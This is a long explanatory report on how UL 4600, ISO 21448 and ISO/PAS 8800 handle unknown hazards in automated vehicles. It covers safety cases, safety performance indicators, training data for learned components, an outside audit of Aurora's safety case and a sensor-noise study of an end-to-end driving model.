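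"We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case." Koopman led the technical drafting of UL 4600, which UL developed in partnership with his company, Edge Case Research. He has also written much of the public explanation of the standard.

### Clauses and prompts

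Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 cover what a safety case must contain. Each numbered clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that list more specific points to address. According to Mobility Engineering, the first edition graded these prompts as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the same four grades and a fifth type of prompt, the "pitfall", which warns against a mistake.

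*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a clause on perception in the December 2019 draft of UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019) calls largely identical to the first edition. Under this clause, the developer must support the claim that perception performs acceptably by measuring how often the system misses an object and how often it reports one that does not exist, and may add other relevant measurements.

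UL 4600 leaves the developer to decide what rates are acceptable and to justify them. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough in a car whose radar and lidar detect nearly all of them, but much too poor in a car that relies on the camera alone.

The table lists some other prompts, as described by Ratiu and colleagues and by Koopman and Widen. A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a safety-related measurement.

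| Subject | What the developer should do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about conditions that are hard to reproduce | Use SPIs | Required |
| Software updates | Consider whether the SPIs need to change | Required |
| Risk assessment | Add up the risks of the whole system | Highly recommended |
| Risk reduction | Predict the remaining risk, then compare the prediction with actual losses | Highly recommended |
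| Safety culture | Measure it | Highly recommended |

Many prompts describe hazards that a design team might overlook. Mobility Engineering's examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman calls the prompts a list of "Did you think of that?" questions, and says developers have to address only those that matter for their vehicle.

Such a list lets one company learn from another's surprises. A developer that has never driven on fresh asphalt can still test for tyre treads because someone else thought of them. But the list cannot include a hazard that no contributor thought of.

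### A safety case for unexpected objects

Koopman (2021) illustrates the form of a safety case with the claim "System avoids pedestrians". The developer supports it with three subclaims: the vehicle detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Each subclaim has its own evidence.

A developer could use the same kind of argument to claim that its vehicle acceptably handles unexpected objects in the road. Suppose a robotaxi has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and reacts to any object that at least two of them detect. A small safety case might look like this.

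| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The vehicle handles unexpected objects in the road acceptably |
| Subclaim 1 | It detects objects in its path early enough to stop |
| Evidence | On a test track, it detected all 300 objects that engineers had kept out of the training data |
| Subclaim 1a | Each sensor misses no more than 1% of objects |
| Evidence | Recordings from test drives, checked by hand |
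| Subclaim 2 | The vehicle drives around a detected object if there is room |
| Evidence | Simulations, compared with track tests |
| Subclaim 3 | It stops if there is no room |
| Evidence | Braking tests on wet and dry roads |
| Doubt about subclaim 1 | Some objects might escape several sensors at once |
| SPI for subclaim 1a | The share of objects that one sensor misses while the other two detect them, with a limit of 1% for each sensor |

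The developer also has to say what "acceptably" means, for example no more than one collision with such an object per 10 million km.

The 300 successful track tests would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the vehicle misses fewer than 1% of objects. But this holds only if the 300 objects resemble those on the road, and engineers could test only objects they had thought of. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a *defeater*, a reason a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. For instance, a polished metal panel might reflect the radar and laser signals away from the car while the camera records only a reflection of the sky.

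Subclaim 1a matters because the vehicle relies on at least two sensors agreeing. If each misses 1% of objects and they fail independently, two or more will miss the same object about 3 times in 10,000.

### What happens after a surprise

Suppose that, a year after launch, the fleet's data show the radar missing 10% of the objects the camera and lidar detect. The engineers find that local builders have switched to hollow plastic barriers, which reflect radar poorly and keep blowing into the road. Nobody had considered such barriers when writing the safety case.

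No car has hit a barrier, because the other two sensors have detected each one. But subclaim 1a is now false, and the probability that two or more sensors miss the same object has risen to about 21 in 10,000, seven times the original figure. If barriers are also hard for the camera to detect at night, the true probability is higher.

The main claim may still be true when a low-level claim fails. Ratiu and colleagues explain that low-level claims can fail more often than high-level ones because other safety mechanisms and margins prevent a local problem from causing an accident. This gives the developer a chance to respond before anyone is hurt.

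UL 4600 has separate clauses on collecting SPI violations and on using SPI data to improve the vehicle. In the argument that Ratiu and colleagues build from the standard, the developer analyses the root cause of a violation and then updates the safety case, the way the fleet operates, or the vehicle. In this example, the developer could improve the radar software, make the cars drive more slowly near building sites, keep them away from those streets or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for Edge Case Research, add that the root cause may lie in testing, procedures or training data.

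The developer could also raise the SPI's limit from 1% to 10%, which would end the violation without changing the cars. This would be legitimate only if the developer could show that the main claim holds even when the radar misses 10% of objects.

Some violations show up only in data from a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million km. A single incident does not disprove the claim, because the claim allows for one. Even two incidents in the first 100 million km would be weak evidence, since a fleet exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of at least two in that distance. The chance of four or more is only 2%, but a developer that waits for the fourth incident before acting accepts three more than if it had acted on the first.

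### Koopman's narrower definition of an SPI

Koopman and Kane quote UL 4600's broad definition of SPIs as performance metrics specifically related to safety. They found that people used the term for almost any measurement, including some with little connection to safety. A smooth ride through bends, for example, makes passengers more comfortable but may have little to do with the crash rate.

They therefore proposed a narrower definition on Koopman's blog. An SPI must be an actual measurement, have a threshold, and determine whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. "The camera misses 1% of objects" is not an SPI, because it has no threshold for how many misses the safety case allows. Other measurements of a product's performance are *key performance indicators* (KPIs), which can be useful for managing a project. Ratiu and colleagues attribute the narrower wording to UL 4600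 itself, so a later edition may have adopted it.

The narrower definition makes a violation harder to dismiss. A company can always argue that a 20% rise in the rate of hard braking is unimportant. But if it has already written that the vehicle is safe only while hard braking stays below a certain rate, exceeding that rate invalidates its safety argument as written.

### Leading and lagging indicators

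*Lagging indicators* measure harm that has already happened, such as collisions or injuries, while *leading indicators* measure events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses or traffic violations. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a note in UL 4600 says that relying only on lagging indicators is unacceptable.

In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman gives the example of a car with two computers, so that one can take over if the other fails. If one of them crashes every 10 minutes, passengers may notice nothing all day, but a safety case that assumed one crash a year is badly wrong. Another example is a fallback mode that engineers expect to work 99% of the time. If it works only 90% of the time, it fails ten times as often as they assumed.

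Leading indicators can also reveal unknown hazards. If the perception system keeps changing its classification of an object, or classifies it with low confidence, the car may have encountered something missing from its training data. The developer can monitor for these signs without knowing in advance what the object will be.

The developer has to check that a leading indicator predicts harm. A company might reduce its rate of hard braking by making its cars brake later, which would improve the indicator but make collisions more likely. This is a reason to follow the standard's recommendation to compare predictions with actual losses.

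### What the indicators can miss

An SPI can show that a claim is false if it is violated, but it cannot show that the claim is true. If all three sensors miss the polished metal panel, they do not disagree, so the SPI for subclaim 1a stays within its limit. The developer would need another indicator, such as unexplained jolts, to discover that the car had driven into something.

Ratiu and colleagues also note that a large safety case has too many claims for a developer to attach an SPI to each one. They propose "meta-SPIs" to measure whether the SPIs are working. One of these counts losses that occurred without any violation at the lower levels of the safety case. A collision with the metal panel would add to this count, showing the developer that its SPIs had given no warning.

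Even a good indicator may leave too little time to respond. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once per million km. In a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, it occurs about once every 50 days. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, it occurs twice a day, or about 60 times during a repair that takes a month. The larger fleet also reveals the problem sooner, but only if somebody recognises one of the first encounters as important.

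Diaz and Woon (2022), in *DRSPI*, propose that the car itself calculate SPIs as it drives, infer from a violation that it may be in an unknown situation, and adjust its behaviour immediately. For example, a robotaxi whose sensors suddenly disagree could slow down before engineers find out why. This would not help with SPIs that require fleet data. Koopman and Kane also caution that an individual car often cannot do anything about a violation.

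### Excluded conditions and incomplete data

A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but under UL 4600 it must then argue that the exclusion does not create unacceptable risk. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip. In the safety case, the developer must argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and give evidence that snow is rare enough in the area that the added risk from these stops is acceptable.

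The standard also does not assume that roads are orderly. If a vehicle needs lane markings or other structure, the developer must say so in the safety case. UL's examples of situations within scope include an overflow parking field with cows and hay bales, and a fire scene where the street is full of people, fire hoses and falling debris. The vehicle doesn't have to provide normal service there, but the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable.

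These rules work best for conditions that developers can name. The developer in the snow example knew that snow was a problem and could look up how often it falls. It could not do the same for the plastic barriers before discovering them. A general ability to stop safely when sensors disagree might handle both conditions.

UL 4600 also requires developers to consider the effects of inaccurate simulations and of incomplete or biased data, including test data and the data used to train learned components. The standard covers changes during the vehicle's life as well, such as new types of object on the road or shifts in how people behave. A company whose test drives included no plastic barriers would therefore have to argue why gaps of this kind do not make the risk unacceptable, even though it cannot list every gap.

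### No required figure for unknown risk

UL 4600 does not require a numerical estimate of the risk from unknown hazards. UL states that the standard defines neither acceptable risk levels nor pass/fail criteria. In Koopman and Widen's summary of the definitions, a system is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. This flexibility lets the standard cover both a delivery robot and a heavy truck, but it could also let a developer argue clearly and consistently for a poor safety target.

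ISO 21448 is more specific than UL 4600 because it requires acceptance criteria and an evaluation of unknown scenarios. But those criteria may be qualitative, so neither standard strictly requires a number.

A developer could still include an allowance for unknown hazards in a UL 4600 safety case. Suppose its target is at most 10 serious injuries per billion km, and it calculates 6 from the hazards it has identified. If test driving and an analysis of severity support an upper bound of 3 from unidentified hazards, the total is 9, which leaves a margin of 1. Adding up only the identified hazards would make the margin look like 4. The prompt to add up risks helps with unknown hazards only if the developer includes an allowance for them.

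Koopman and Widen argue that the standards differ more deeply in how they treat uncertainty at release. In their view, ISO 21448 presumes the developer can find enough scenarios before release to remove all unreasonable risk. Under UL 4600, a developer may expect the risk to be acceptable at release while acknowledging that this expectation is quite uncertain. SPIs and field feedback then help the developer find out whether the expectation was right.

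Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448, like UL 4600, allows for repeated improvement as new hazards emerge. But UL 4600 also directly links what a company measures on the road to the claims it made before release. Developers can use the two standards together, since UL 4600 covers the contribution that conformance with ISO 21448 makes to a safety case. For example, the result of an ISO-style test drive could serve as evidence for a claim about unwanted braking.

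### Who assesses the safety case

According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, UL 4600 divides the work between a self-assessment and an independent assessment. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team judge the technical substance of the safety case. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

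This is practical because the development team knows the vehicle best, but it is a weakness for unknown hazards. If nobody on the team thought of plastic barriers when designing the vehicle, the same people may not think of them when assessing it. An independent assessor with different experience might, but identifying missed hazards goes beyond checking that the documents are complete and traceable.

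Koopman told Mobility Engineering that the assessor may be an employee of the company, though he encourages companies to use a third party. A company does not have to publish its safety case or announce that it conforms to the standard. The assessment report states how far the company conforms but does not reveal what the safety case contains, so the public may have no way to check the argument.

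In another post on the page about SPIs, Koopman warns that some companies' claims of conformance to safety standards cover only the hardware, although much of the safety depends on software. He adds that other claims rest on the judgement of people who report to the engineering manager and may feel pressure to approve.

Conformance to UL 4600 also "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle", according to a UL statement quoted by The Robot Report, though UL says it promotes more rigorous engineering.

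### Edge Case's audit of Aurora

In 2026, the self-driving truck company Aurora published the result of an outside review of its safety case. The reviewer, Edge Case (formerly Edge Case Research), had helped UL develop the standard. Aurora hired the reviewer in the first quarter, while expanding its network of driverless trucks, and the audit took three months.

Edge Case reviewed the structure of the entire safety case but only a sample of its claims, and says it chose the sample independently. It compared Aurora's work with safety elements set out by NHTSA and with standards and best practices including UL 4600, ISO 26262 and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. The press release does not mention ISO 21448, although its list ends with "and more".

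The auditors found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". According to the release, they also confirmed that Aurora's safety claims "are backed by hard facts". The release does not give the number of claims in the sample, describe any weaknesses, include the evidence or state that Aurora conforms to UL 4600.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. According to the release, he does not select projects or review or influence the content of reports. That separation reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because Edge Case was assessing a paying client run by one of its own directors. Readers could better judge the audit's independence if they could see the detailed findings.

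In a well-structured safety case, engineers have divided the main claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can follow and check. The finding that Aurora actively maintains the safety case matters even more for unknown hazards, because an argument that nobody updates cannot reflect surprises from the road. But a well-structured safety case can still contain a false claim, as in the example about unexpected objects, where the argument had the same structure before and after the plastic barriers appeared.

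The sample's value depends on its size and on how Edge Case chose it. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* calls it "representative", a word the press release does not use. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims, of which 10 lack adequate support. Auditors who check 100 claims at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If only one claim lacks adequate support, their chance falls to 10%. Auditors can improve their chances by concentrating on the claims they consider most doubtful, but the results are then weaker evidence about the rest.

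A sample of claims cannot include one that the developer failed to make. The review of the whole structure could reveal a missing claim if a standard lists the topic or an auditor happens to think of it, but it cannot show how many hazards neither Aurora nor Edge Case has thought of.

### The proposal to redefine safety

Koopman and Widen want to replace the definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO 21448 takes from ISO 26262. They write that, in practice, carmakers list hazards, reduce the risk of each one and treat the vehicle as safe when no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk. This method does not assess hazards missing from the list.

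They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, usually including a limit on total risk. Other constraints could restrict the vehicle's behaviour without requiring the developer to predict every consequence. For example, a robotaxi might have to avoid any street where another robotaxi has just got stuck. That rule can prevent a line of stranded cars even if nobody yet knows what stopped the first one.

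Their definition of a safety case also drops the words "in a given environment". Without a human driver to decide when conditions are too dangerous to continue, a driverless vehicle has to make that decision itself. They therefore think its developer should have to argue for acceptable safety even when the vehicle is outside its ODD.

The best argument against new definitions is that the existing ones are already broad enough. ISO 26262's criterion for judging risk is "valid societal moral concepts", which could cover much more than an average crash rate. ISO 21448 treats an omission from the specification as a functional insufficiency and requires an evaluation of unknown scenarios. UL 4600 lets developers include constraints in the safety case, and its snow example covers a vehicle caught outside its ODD. New definitions would also create work, since companies would have to revise existing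 safety cases and agree on how to test constraints that are less precise than a rate.

Koopman and Widen anticipate this reply and argue that companies mainly interested in compliance will choose the cheapest interpretation, and that a standard should state its meaning directly. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman compares the absence of unreasonable risk to food that is merely not poisonous, when most people would also want it to be edible.

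Koopman and Widen's answer is persuasive where a company can meet a standard's wording while ignoring an obvious danger. It is weaker for dangers that nobody has recognised, and they say it is unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk before deployment. Their proposal would help mainly by making field feedback, which UL 4600 already requires, part of the definition of safety engineering. A company that stopped looking for new hazards after release could then no longer claim to be practising safety engineering.

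## What the standards ask of machine-learned components

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 set most of their requirements for the whole vehicle or for the argument about its safety. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024, has more guidance on training data. Its introduction describes it as tailoring or extending ISO 21448 and the functional safety standard, ISO 26262, for the parts of a vehicle that use AI.

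### From vehicle requirements to training data

ISO 21448 covers AI-based algorithms, but its guidance on machine learning is in Annex D.2, which, like Annex C, is informative and so imposes no requirements.

As one example of an incomplete specification, ISO describes a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits the sign. Training data largely specify a learned component's behavior, so the component may fail in the same way if the data contain no such sign, even if the written specification includes it.

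UL 4600 requires an argument about incomplete or biased training data, but the developer decides how much data is enough and has to defend that decision.

ISO/PAS 8800 goes further into the training process. Engineers use the vehicle's safety requirements to derive requirements for the AI system, and use those to derive requirements for the data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes the stages of the ISO/PAS 8800 dataset lifecycle as requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. During these stages, engineers look for gaps in the data that could make the system unsafe and check properties such as accuracy, completeness, independence and representativeness. A dataset is incomplete, for example, if the car will drive at night but the data contain no night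 scenes. Training and test data are not independent if neighbouring frames of one video end up in both, because some test images are then almost identical to training images.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of deriving a requirement from a hazard. A Level 2 car is designed to offer hands-off driving only on motorways, but it may misclassify a similar road beside a motorway as the motorway itself and offer the feature there. The resulting requirement is that the component correctly judge whether the car is inside its ODD at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

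These two limits are far apart. The component computes its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each computation counts as a classification, an error rate of 1% would permit 1,800 errors in that time. The same paper gives one undesired event per million km as a possible target for the vehicle. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, which meets the target only if no more than one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. Kaushik Madala, a safety engineer at kVA by UL, says in UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles* that it is still an open question how to derive acceptable model performance from a vehicle's acceptance criteria.

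ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building an argument specific to each project. ISO writes in the introduction that AI applications vary too widely and develop too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk. The document concentrates on machine learning but, according to ISO's catalogue, does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. It leaves the hazard analysis to other standards, including ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083, which covers the safety of automated driving systems.

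ISO/TS 5083 takes the same approach to learned components. It was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 was published, and ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, an ISO project for the first part of a new ISO 8800 series, covers definitions and concepts.

### Why representative data may not be enough

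Frequency-weighted training, which minimises the average error over collected data, can handle a rare situation badly, either because the data doesn't include it or because the training loss doesn't reflect the harm an error would cause. Both problems can remain even when the data is representative.

Suppose a car on a motorway encounters an overturned lorry across its lanes once every 50 million km on average, and a developer collects 5 million km of driving that faithfully represents the ODD. There is a 90% chance that the data contain no such lorry. The dataset is still statistically representative, because a sample of this size will usually leave out something this rare.

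The developer might be lucky and record one such lorry. At 100 km/h and two images per second, 5 million km of driving produces 360 million images. If the lorry is visible for ten seconds, it appears in 20 of them. Even if the loss on each of those 20 images is 1,000 times the ordinary loss, together they contribute only about 0.006% of the total. The lorry is ten times as common in these data as on the road, so data that matched the road would give it even less weight.

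Collecting thousands of lorry images would not necessarily correct the second fault. From a distance, the roof of an overturned lorry may look to a camera exactly like a large sign above the road. Suppose 1,000 of these views show a sign for every one that shows a lorry. A component trained to minimise its average loss would then give a probability of about 0.1% that the object is a lorry. This probability is correct, so further training on the same images could not improve it.

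If hitting a lorry is 10,000 times as harmful as braking for a sign, and the probability of a lorry is 0.001, driving on has an expected harm of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, compared with about 1 for braking. The car should therefore brake, but a car that acts on the most probable class will treat the object as a sign and drive on.

Braking every time would produce 1,000 false alarms per lorry, or one every 50,000 km, which is 200 times the limit in the earlier emergency-braking example. The developer would probably need a sensor that can distinguish a lorry from a sign.

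Requiring complete data helps with missing data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe complete data as covering both safety-critical scenarios and the rest of the input space. But adding 2,000 images of overturned lorries to a dataset makes it more complete and less representative of real driving. The developer can avoid this conflict by training on data with extra rare cases and estimating how often the car fails on separate data that match real driving conditions.

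Average performance figures can hide both faults. Madala says that a pedestrian detector with 95% accuracy may be much less accurate for people of a certain age or in certain clothes. He also says that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18% of American pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways. A team that makes this assumption could leave such pedestrians out of its data requirements and then judge the dataset complete.

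### Six remedies

The table compares how the three documents treat six possible remedies. None of the documents is organised around these remedies, so the marks involve some interpretation. For ISO/PAS 8800, "recommended" includes guidance in informative annexes.

| Remedy | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect or synthesise rare cases | Left to the developer (8.3.2, system modification) | Argument about gaps in the data required; method left to the developer (data requirements) | Recommended where the data miss safety-critical scenarios (11.4) |
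| Give rare cases more weight in training | Left to the developer (8.3.2) | Left to the developer | Left to the developer (10.5 and Annex G give examples of measures) |
| Set a requirement for each hazard, however rare | Required for each hazardous behaviour, but not for each cause (6.5) | Left to the developer, who defines acceptable risk in the safety case | Recommended as part of deriving AI safety requirements (9) |
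| Detect unfamiliar input and fall back | Left to the developer (8.3.3 and 8.3.4 cover restrictions and handover) | Argument about leaving the ODD required; method left to the developer (ODD requirements) | Recommended (Annex G) |
| Narrow the ODD | Left to the developer (8.3.3) | Left to the developer, but an argument that the exclusion is safe is required (ODD requirements) | Left to the developer (9.5.3, input space) |
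| Retrain from field data | Process for resolving field issues required (13.4); retraining left to the developer | Use of field data required; retraining left to the developer (SPI clauses) | Monitoring and re-approval of changes required (14); retraining left to the developer |

Developers have to address the rare hazards they recognise, but none of the three documents prescribes a particular change to training. Weighting errors by their harm has the least support. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists training measures including robust learning, transfer learning and data augmentation, but no heading in the list refers to such weighting.

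Simulators can produce scenes that are too rare, costly or dangerous to record. However, the component may learn how the simulator draws an overturned lorry and still fail to recognise a real one. The developer therefore needs to test the component on at least some real overturned lorries.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe monitors meant to detect unfamiliar input, including hazards nobody has named, by comparing live sensor data with the training data or watching for changes in the component's confidence. False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it stops the car unnecessarily once every 1,000 km, it does so 50,000 times for every overturned lorry. It would also catch other unfamiliar objects, which might make some of those stops acceptable. But it may miss a lorry that looks like a familiar road sign. Madala warns that a network can assign a high probability to an answer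 that engineers should have little confidence in.

A large fleet can solve much of the problem of missing data. Engineers find errors in the recordings from vehicles on the road, correct the labels, retrain the component and send it back to the fleet, a cycle they call a *data flywheel*. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. If an overturned lorry appears once every 50 million km, that distance would include about 290 of them. Engineers still have to find these encounters among all the other recordings, and one useful clue is a driver braking hard when the software would have driven on.

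### Following an overturned lorry through the process

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by what the developer knows. Engineers know that lorries can overturn, so this scenario can be "known" even if the training data contain no example of it. Madala stresses that the engineers' knowledge does not mean the vehicle can recognise an overturned lorry.

Under Clause 6 of ISO 21448, the developer first identifies failing to brake for an obstacle as hazardous behaviour, and the lorry's rarity is no reason to drop it at this stage. Under ISO 26262, a hazard's rating also depends on exposure, or how often the dangerous situation arises. A hazard with the worst ratings for severity and controllability falls from the strictest class, D, to the mildest, A, if exposure is very low. At that exposure, a hazard that drivers could normally control would receive no safety class. Abbaspour and colleagues show that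 the initial rating under ISO 21448 uses only severity and controllability. A collision with a lorry at motorway speed therefore needs an acceptance criterion, however rare it is.

The criterion itself also depends on frequency. Suppose the developer accepts one failure to brake for a stationary obstacle per 10 million km, and the car encounters an overturned lorry once per 50 million km. If it drove into every one, those collisions would account for only a fifth of the accepted failures, so the car could meet the criterion without ever recognising an overturned lorry.

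Under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, the developer looks for conditions that could cause a failure. The developer may list overturned lorries separately or include them under "stationary vehicle", in which case tests on upright lorries could count as covering overturned ones too.

Suppose the team lists the overturned lorry separately and follows ISO/PAS 8800. It writes a requirement that the component detect at least 99% of overturned lorries from 150 metres away. It then links this to a data requirement, such as images of 100 different overturned lorries showing the roof, the underside and both ends, by day and by night. When the team checks its existing dataset against this requirement, it finds no images of overturned lorries. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed* (2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 traces hazardous behaviour to its causes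 using a similar example, a training set that lacks a certain class of animal.

The developer obtains 2,000 images of 100 lorries and sets aside the images of 20 lorries for testing. The remaining 1,600 are a tiny share of the 360 million images in the training set. Even if the loss on each were 1,000 times the loss on an ordinary image, they would contribute only about 0.4% of the total loss at first. Repeating each image 25 times would raise this to about 10%.

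Suppose the component then detects all 20 test lorries. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that it misses fewer than 14% of such lorries. To support the 99% requirement, it would have to detect about 300 different lorries without a miss. Overall accuracy would not help find a problem, because in a test set of a million objects, missing all 20 lorries would lower it by 0.002 percentage points.

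The standards require a change once a test shows that the component fails one of the developer's requirements. If the component detects only 12 of the 20 lorries, the developer cannot claim to meet the 99% requirement. Clause 8 of ISO 21448 then applies, but the developer could add a lidar or make the car drive more slowly instead of changing the model. If the developer retrains the model, ISO/PAS 8800 requires it to approve the new version before release.

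A written justification can be enough at the earlier step, when the developer decides whether overturned lorries need their own requirement. The developer could argue that such lorries are too rare to matter, as ISO did for the moving beverage can. That would be hard to argue for a car known to hit every overturned lorry, because ISO 21448 does not allow a known scenario to pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. But the developer judges what is unreasonable, and if it has never tested the scenario, it may not know how the car would respond. If nobody lists overturned lorries at all, the developer needs only its general argument about unknown scenarios.

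### End-to-end models

The lorry example depends on engineers being able to check whether the car has detected the lorry. ISO 21448 describes a system that senses its surroundings, plans what to do and then acts. The tests in Clause 10 are divided into the same three parts.

An *end-to-end model* is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. Abbaspour and colleagues distinguish several types. Some produce intermediate results, such as a list of detected objects or a lane map. Others have no explicit perception task, and a third group builds on models that process both images and language.

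With a model that has no perception output, engineers cannot directly test a requirement to detect 99% of overturned lorries, only whether the planned path avoids them. If the path does not avoid a lorry, they cannot tell from it whether the model failed to detect the lorry or detected it and planned badly. The test also takes more computation, because a detector can process 300 separate images, but testing the car's behaviour may take 300 simulated drives, in which each steering movement changes what the cameras record next. Retraining the model on lorries could also change how the car keeps its lane or responds to traffic lights.

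Developers could add an output that lists the objects the model has detected. The list would help with testing only if the planned path depended on the same information. Otherwise the model could list a lorry correctly and still plan a path through it.

The case for end-to-end models is that separate stages lose information and pass on their errors. A detector that reports only "unknown object, 60% confidence" discards details that the planner might have used. Abbaspour and colleagues say the industry is moving towards unified models partly to reduce such losses. Using a unified model also leaves the vehicle's acceptance criteria unchanged, because a limit on failures to brake does not depend on how the software is organised.

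An end-to-end model can comply with ISO 21448, but the developer has less evidence from individual stages and must rely more on tests of the whole vehicle, which are least practical for rare hazards. ISO/PAS 8800 has an informative annex on identifying software units within neural networks, which may help if a network has parts that engineers can test separately.

### One noise limit for different kinds of driving

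*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, June 2026) examined how much sensor noise Alpamayo R1, an end-to-end driving model, could tolerate. Alpamayo R1 is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which produces a planned path together with a sentence explaining it, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead." Priyadershi and Frtunikj work at NVIDIA, which developed the model. They write that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLA planners, so they used ISO 21448 as the closest available framework.

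The researchers ran the model on 1,996 video clips of real driving, both unaltered and under eight artificial disturbances: four levels of random noise (10, 30, 50 and 70, from weakest to strongest), two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter image. This gave 15,968 disturbed runs. For each run, they measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the car had actually taken. They set the noise limit at the highest tested level at which this error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images.

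The limit for all the clips together was 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj criticise using a single limit, which they describe as widespread practice, because the limits differed between driving situations.

| Situation | Clips | Error on clean images (m) | Noise limit | Share of high-severity changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving slightly right, for example around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 | 30 | 13.6% |
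| Keeping the lane | 213 | 1.31 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stopping at a signal | 302 | 2.47 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 2.12 | 70 | 8.8% |

The single limit was too strict for four of the six situations with at least 30 clips. It was too loose only for moving slightly right, a result based on seven clips. Those clips still show how an average can hide a rare situation. At the strongest noise level, their error rose by 1.13 metres, but this raised the average over all 1,558 clips in the table by only about 5 millimetres.

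The evidence for different limits is weaker than the table suggests. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit was 70 in only 56% of the samples for stopping at a signal and 58% for crossing an intersection. The overall limit was also close to 70, since the average error at 70 for the clips in the table was 2.214 metres, just above the permitted 2.209 metres.

The 15% rule also allows more additional error in situations where the model was already inaccurate. The allowance is 47 centimetres when turning right but only 20 centimetres when keeping the lane. The three situations with the largest errors on clean images all received the higher noise limit. A fixed allowance in centimetres might have ranked the situations differently.

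The last column of the table shows how severe the errors were. The model's explanation changed in 34% of the disturbed runs, and in those runs the planned path differed from the path on clean images 5.3 times as much as when the explanation stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj divided the runs with changed explanations into six bands by the size of this difference and called the top two "high-severity". Stopping at a signal tolerated more noise than keeping the lane, but its share of high-severity changes was about four times as high. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose specifying limits on both noise and severe errors for each situation.

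Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that failures at signals and intersections are rare but large. For intersections, their counts support "large" but not "rare". Across all eight disturbances, the explanation changed in about 36% of intersection runs, compared with 26% of lane-keeping runs. The severity bands measure differences between planned paths, not collisions, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they have no data on actual harm. A car on the road also could not use a changed explanation as a warning in the same way, because it would have no clean version of the scene to compare with.

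The study shows how a developer could set separate requirements for different situations under ISO 21448, but only for disturbances and situations the developer has named. The other 438 clips fit none of the seven categories, so they have no noise limit of their own.

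## What happened when deployed vehicles met unhandled hazards

Vehicles in service encounter situations that no one chose to include in tests. Under Clause 13 of ISO 21448, the developer's work continues after deployment.

### From an incident back to the design

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 takes up about three of the standard's roughly 180 pages. It mainly covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. The introduction gives "field monitoring of SOTIF incidents" as an example of work in this phase. The definitions also allow for later discoveries, since a functional insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle".

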